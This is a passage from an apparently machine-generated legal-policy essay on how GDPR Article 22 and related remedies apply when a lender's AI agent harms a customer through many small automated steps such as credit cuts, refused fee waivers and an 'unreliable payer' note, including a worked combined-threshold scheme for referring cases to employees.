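The right to this kind of explanation partly avoids the argument over adding steps together. On the single-decision reading, Article 22 might cover only the fourth cut. But if the agent made that cut because of the note, an explanation of what it "actually applied" has to include the note, even if the note was not a decision in its own right. The customer can therefore learn about earlier steps that they couldn't contest separately, but only if those steps contributed to the cut. If the eight slower queues had nothing to do with it, the lender could leave them out.

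### Finding the step to contest

The customer will notice the five cuts and the six refusals. She may notice that support is slow, but not that an agent sent her to a slower queue, and she cannot see the note. In the EU, a controller that makes decisions covered by Article 22 must tell people so when it collects their data, but it does not have to announce each decision. The UK's Article 22C goes further and requires the controller to give people information about the decisions it makes about them. But this covers only significant decisions, so a UK lender could choose not to tell her about the note if it considered the note too minor.

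Her best option is an ordinary request for her personal data, which she can make whether or not Article 22 applies. The lender should then give her the note along with her payment history. She would have to ask broadly, because she doesn't know what she is looking for.

The Digital Omnibus could make broad requests easier for controllers to refuse or charge for. The European Commission's proposed preamble would treat "overly broad and undifferentiated requests" as excessive, which would allow both responses. The Commission also wanted controllers to be able to refuse people who used the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The drivers who sued Uber and Ola to gather evidence about their employment status might have faced that objection. The Council's May draft is narrower and requires the controller to demonstrate an "abusive intention". A European Trade Union Institute study,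 described on the netzpolitik.org page *Digitaler Omnibus*, concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights.

Once the customer has her file, it makes more sense for her to contest the note than the latest cut, because so much followed from the note. But the note is also the hardest of the agent's actions to bring under Article 22. The cut is the more obvious choice because it clearly affected her, and she can ask for human intervention if Article 22 covers it, but winning would restore only £100.

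She can challenge the note without Article 22. The GDPR lets people have inaccurate data corrected. It also lets them demand that the controller stop using disputed data, apart from storing them, while it checks their accuracy. If the lender's own payment system caused the two missed payments, she could use this right to immediately stop the agent from relying on the note, instead of waiting a month. The right is weaker if the payments were late, because "unreliable payer" is then partly an opinion and the lender may confirm it.

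### Remedies that do not need one decision

Because so much depends on finding the right step, some remedies look at the agent's treatment of a person as a whole. Mike wants impact assessments to cover combined effects over time. Before using the agent, the lender could run it on 1,000 past accounts for a simulated 90 days and report both the average loss of credit and the losses of the worst-treated customers. Under the Council's May draft, the European Data Protection Board would write a common method for these assessments and could require such a test. The strongest objection is that simulated customers don't react. A real customer who loses £100 of credit may then miss another payment, which may lead the agent to treat her more harshly than the simulation predicted.

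Mike also asks regulators to explain when a series of steps crosses the threshold of Article 22. One answer would be to keep a running total for other kinds of action, as with credit cuts, and bring in an employee when it reaches a set level. British financial regulation already has a similar rule, which requires credit card companies to intervene when a customer has paid more in interest, fees and charges over 18 months than in repayments of the debt itself, even if each charge was small.

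An agent could easily stay within separate limits for each type of action. Suppose the lender allows £300 in credit cuts, £50 in refused waivers and five uses of a slower queue in 90 days. The agent could cut £300 of credit, refuse four waivers worth no more than £50 in total and use the slower queue five times without having to refer the case to an employee. A combined total avoids this by counting each action as a share of its own limit and adding the shares. The agent must stop before any action that would take the total above 100%.

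| Next action | Share of its limit | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| £100 cut | 33% | 33% |
| £12 waiver refused | 24% | 57% |
| Slower queue | 20% | 77% |
| £100 cut | 33% | 111%: an employee decides first |

In this order, an employee would see the customer's account while her limit was still £1,900. If one in ten of the lender's 15,000 customers reached the total once every 90 days, employees would have about 17 accounts to review each day, which would take less than three hours at ten minutes each.

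But somebody has to choose the limits. A lender could set them so high that nobody reached them. A regulator's figures would treat a customer who never uses her last £300 the same as one who needs it for food. The total also leaves out any effect the lender doesn't measure, such as a note on file.

A periodic review would catch some of what the total misses. The EU's Platform Work Directive includes a version of this, with evaluations every two years. A lender could apply the idea to individuals by having an employee read each customer's whole file once a year. At 20 minutes per file, reviewing 15,000 customers would take 5,000 hours, the work of about three full-time employees. The employee would see the cuts, the queues and the note together. But this customer lost her account on day 90, so a yearly review could easily come nine months too late.

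The AEPD's proposal to make agents' actions reversible works better when errors are discovered late. If the note turned out to be wrong, the lender could undo everything that followed it, restoring £400 of credit and refunding £60 in fees. Only the first cut and the first refusal, which came before the note, would stand. This would be more generous than the reruns justify, since the agent would probably have refused one or two of the waivers anyway, but it would be quick and would spare the customer an argument about each step. Its main weakness is that a refund can't undo harm outside the lender's systems, such as a costlier loan she took out in the meantime.

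Sarra would make the controller prove that a human intervened in each decision, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal put a similar burden on Uber. This would help the customer with the account closure, which the lender claims an employee decided. It would not help with the other 60 actions, because the lender doesn't claim that anyone reviewed them. The dispute over those actions is whether the note influenced later steps.

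The burden of proof could cover that as well. A court could presume that an agent relied on a note it had access to, as the Bayreuth judges did with SCHUFA's score, and leave the lender to show otherwise with reruns. The lender would object that it can hardly prove the note had no influence when the system gives different answers to the same question. That is a fair objection for any single refusal, but the lender could still test whether the note affects the pattern over many runs.
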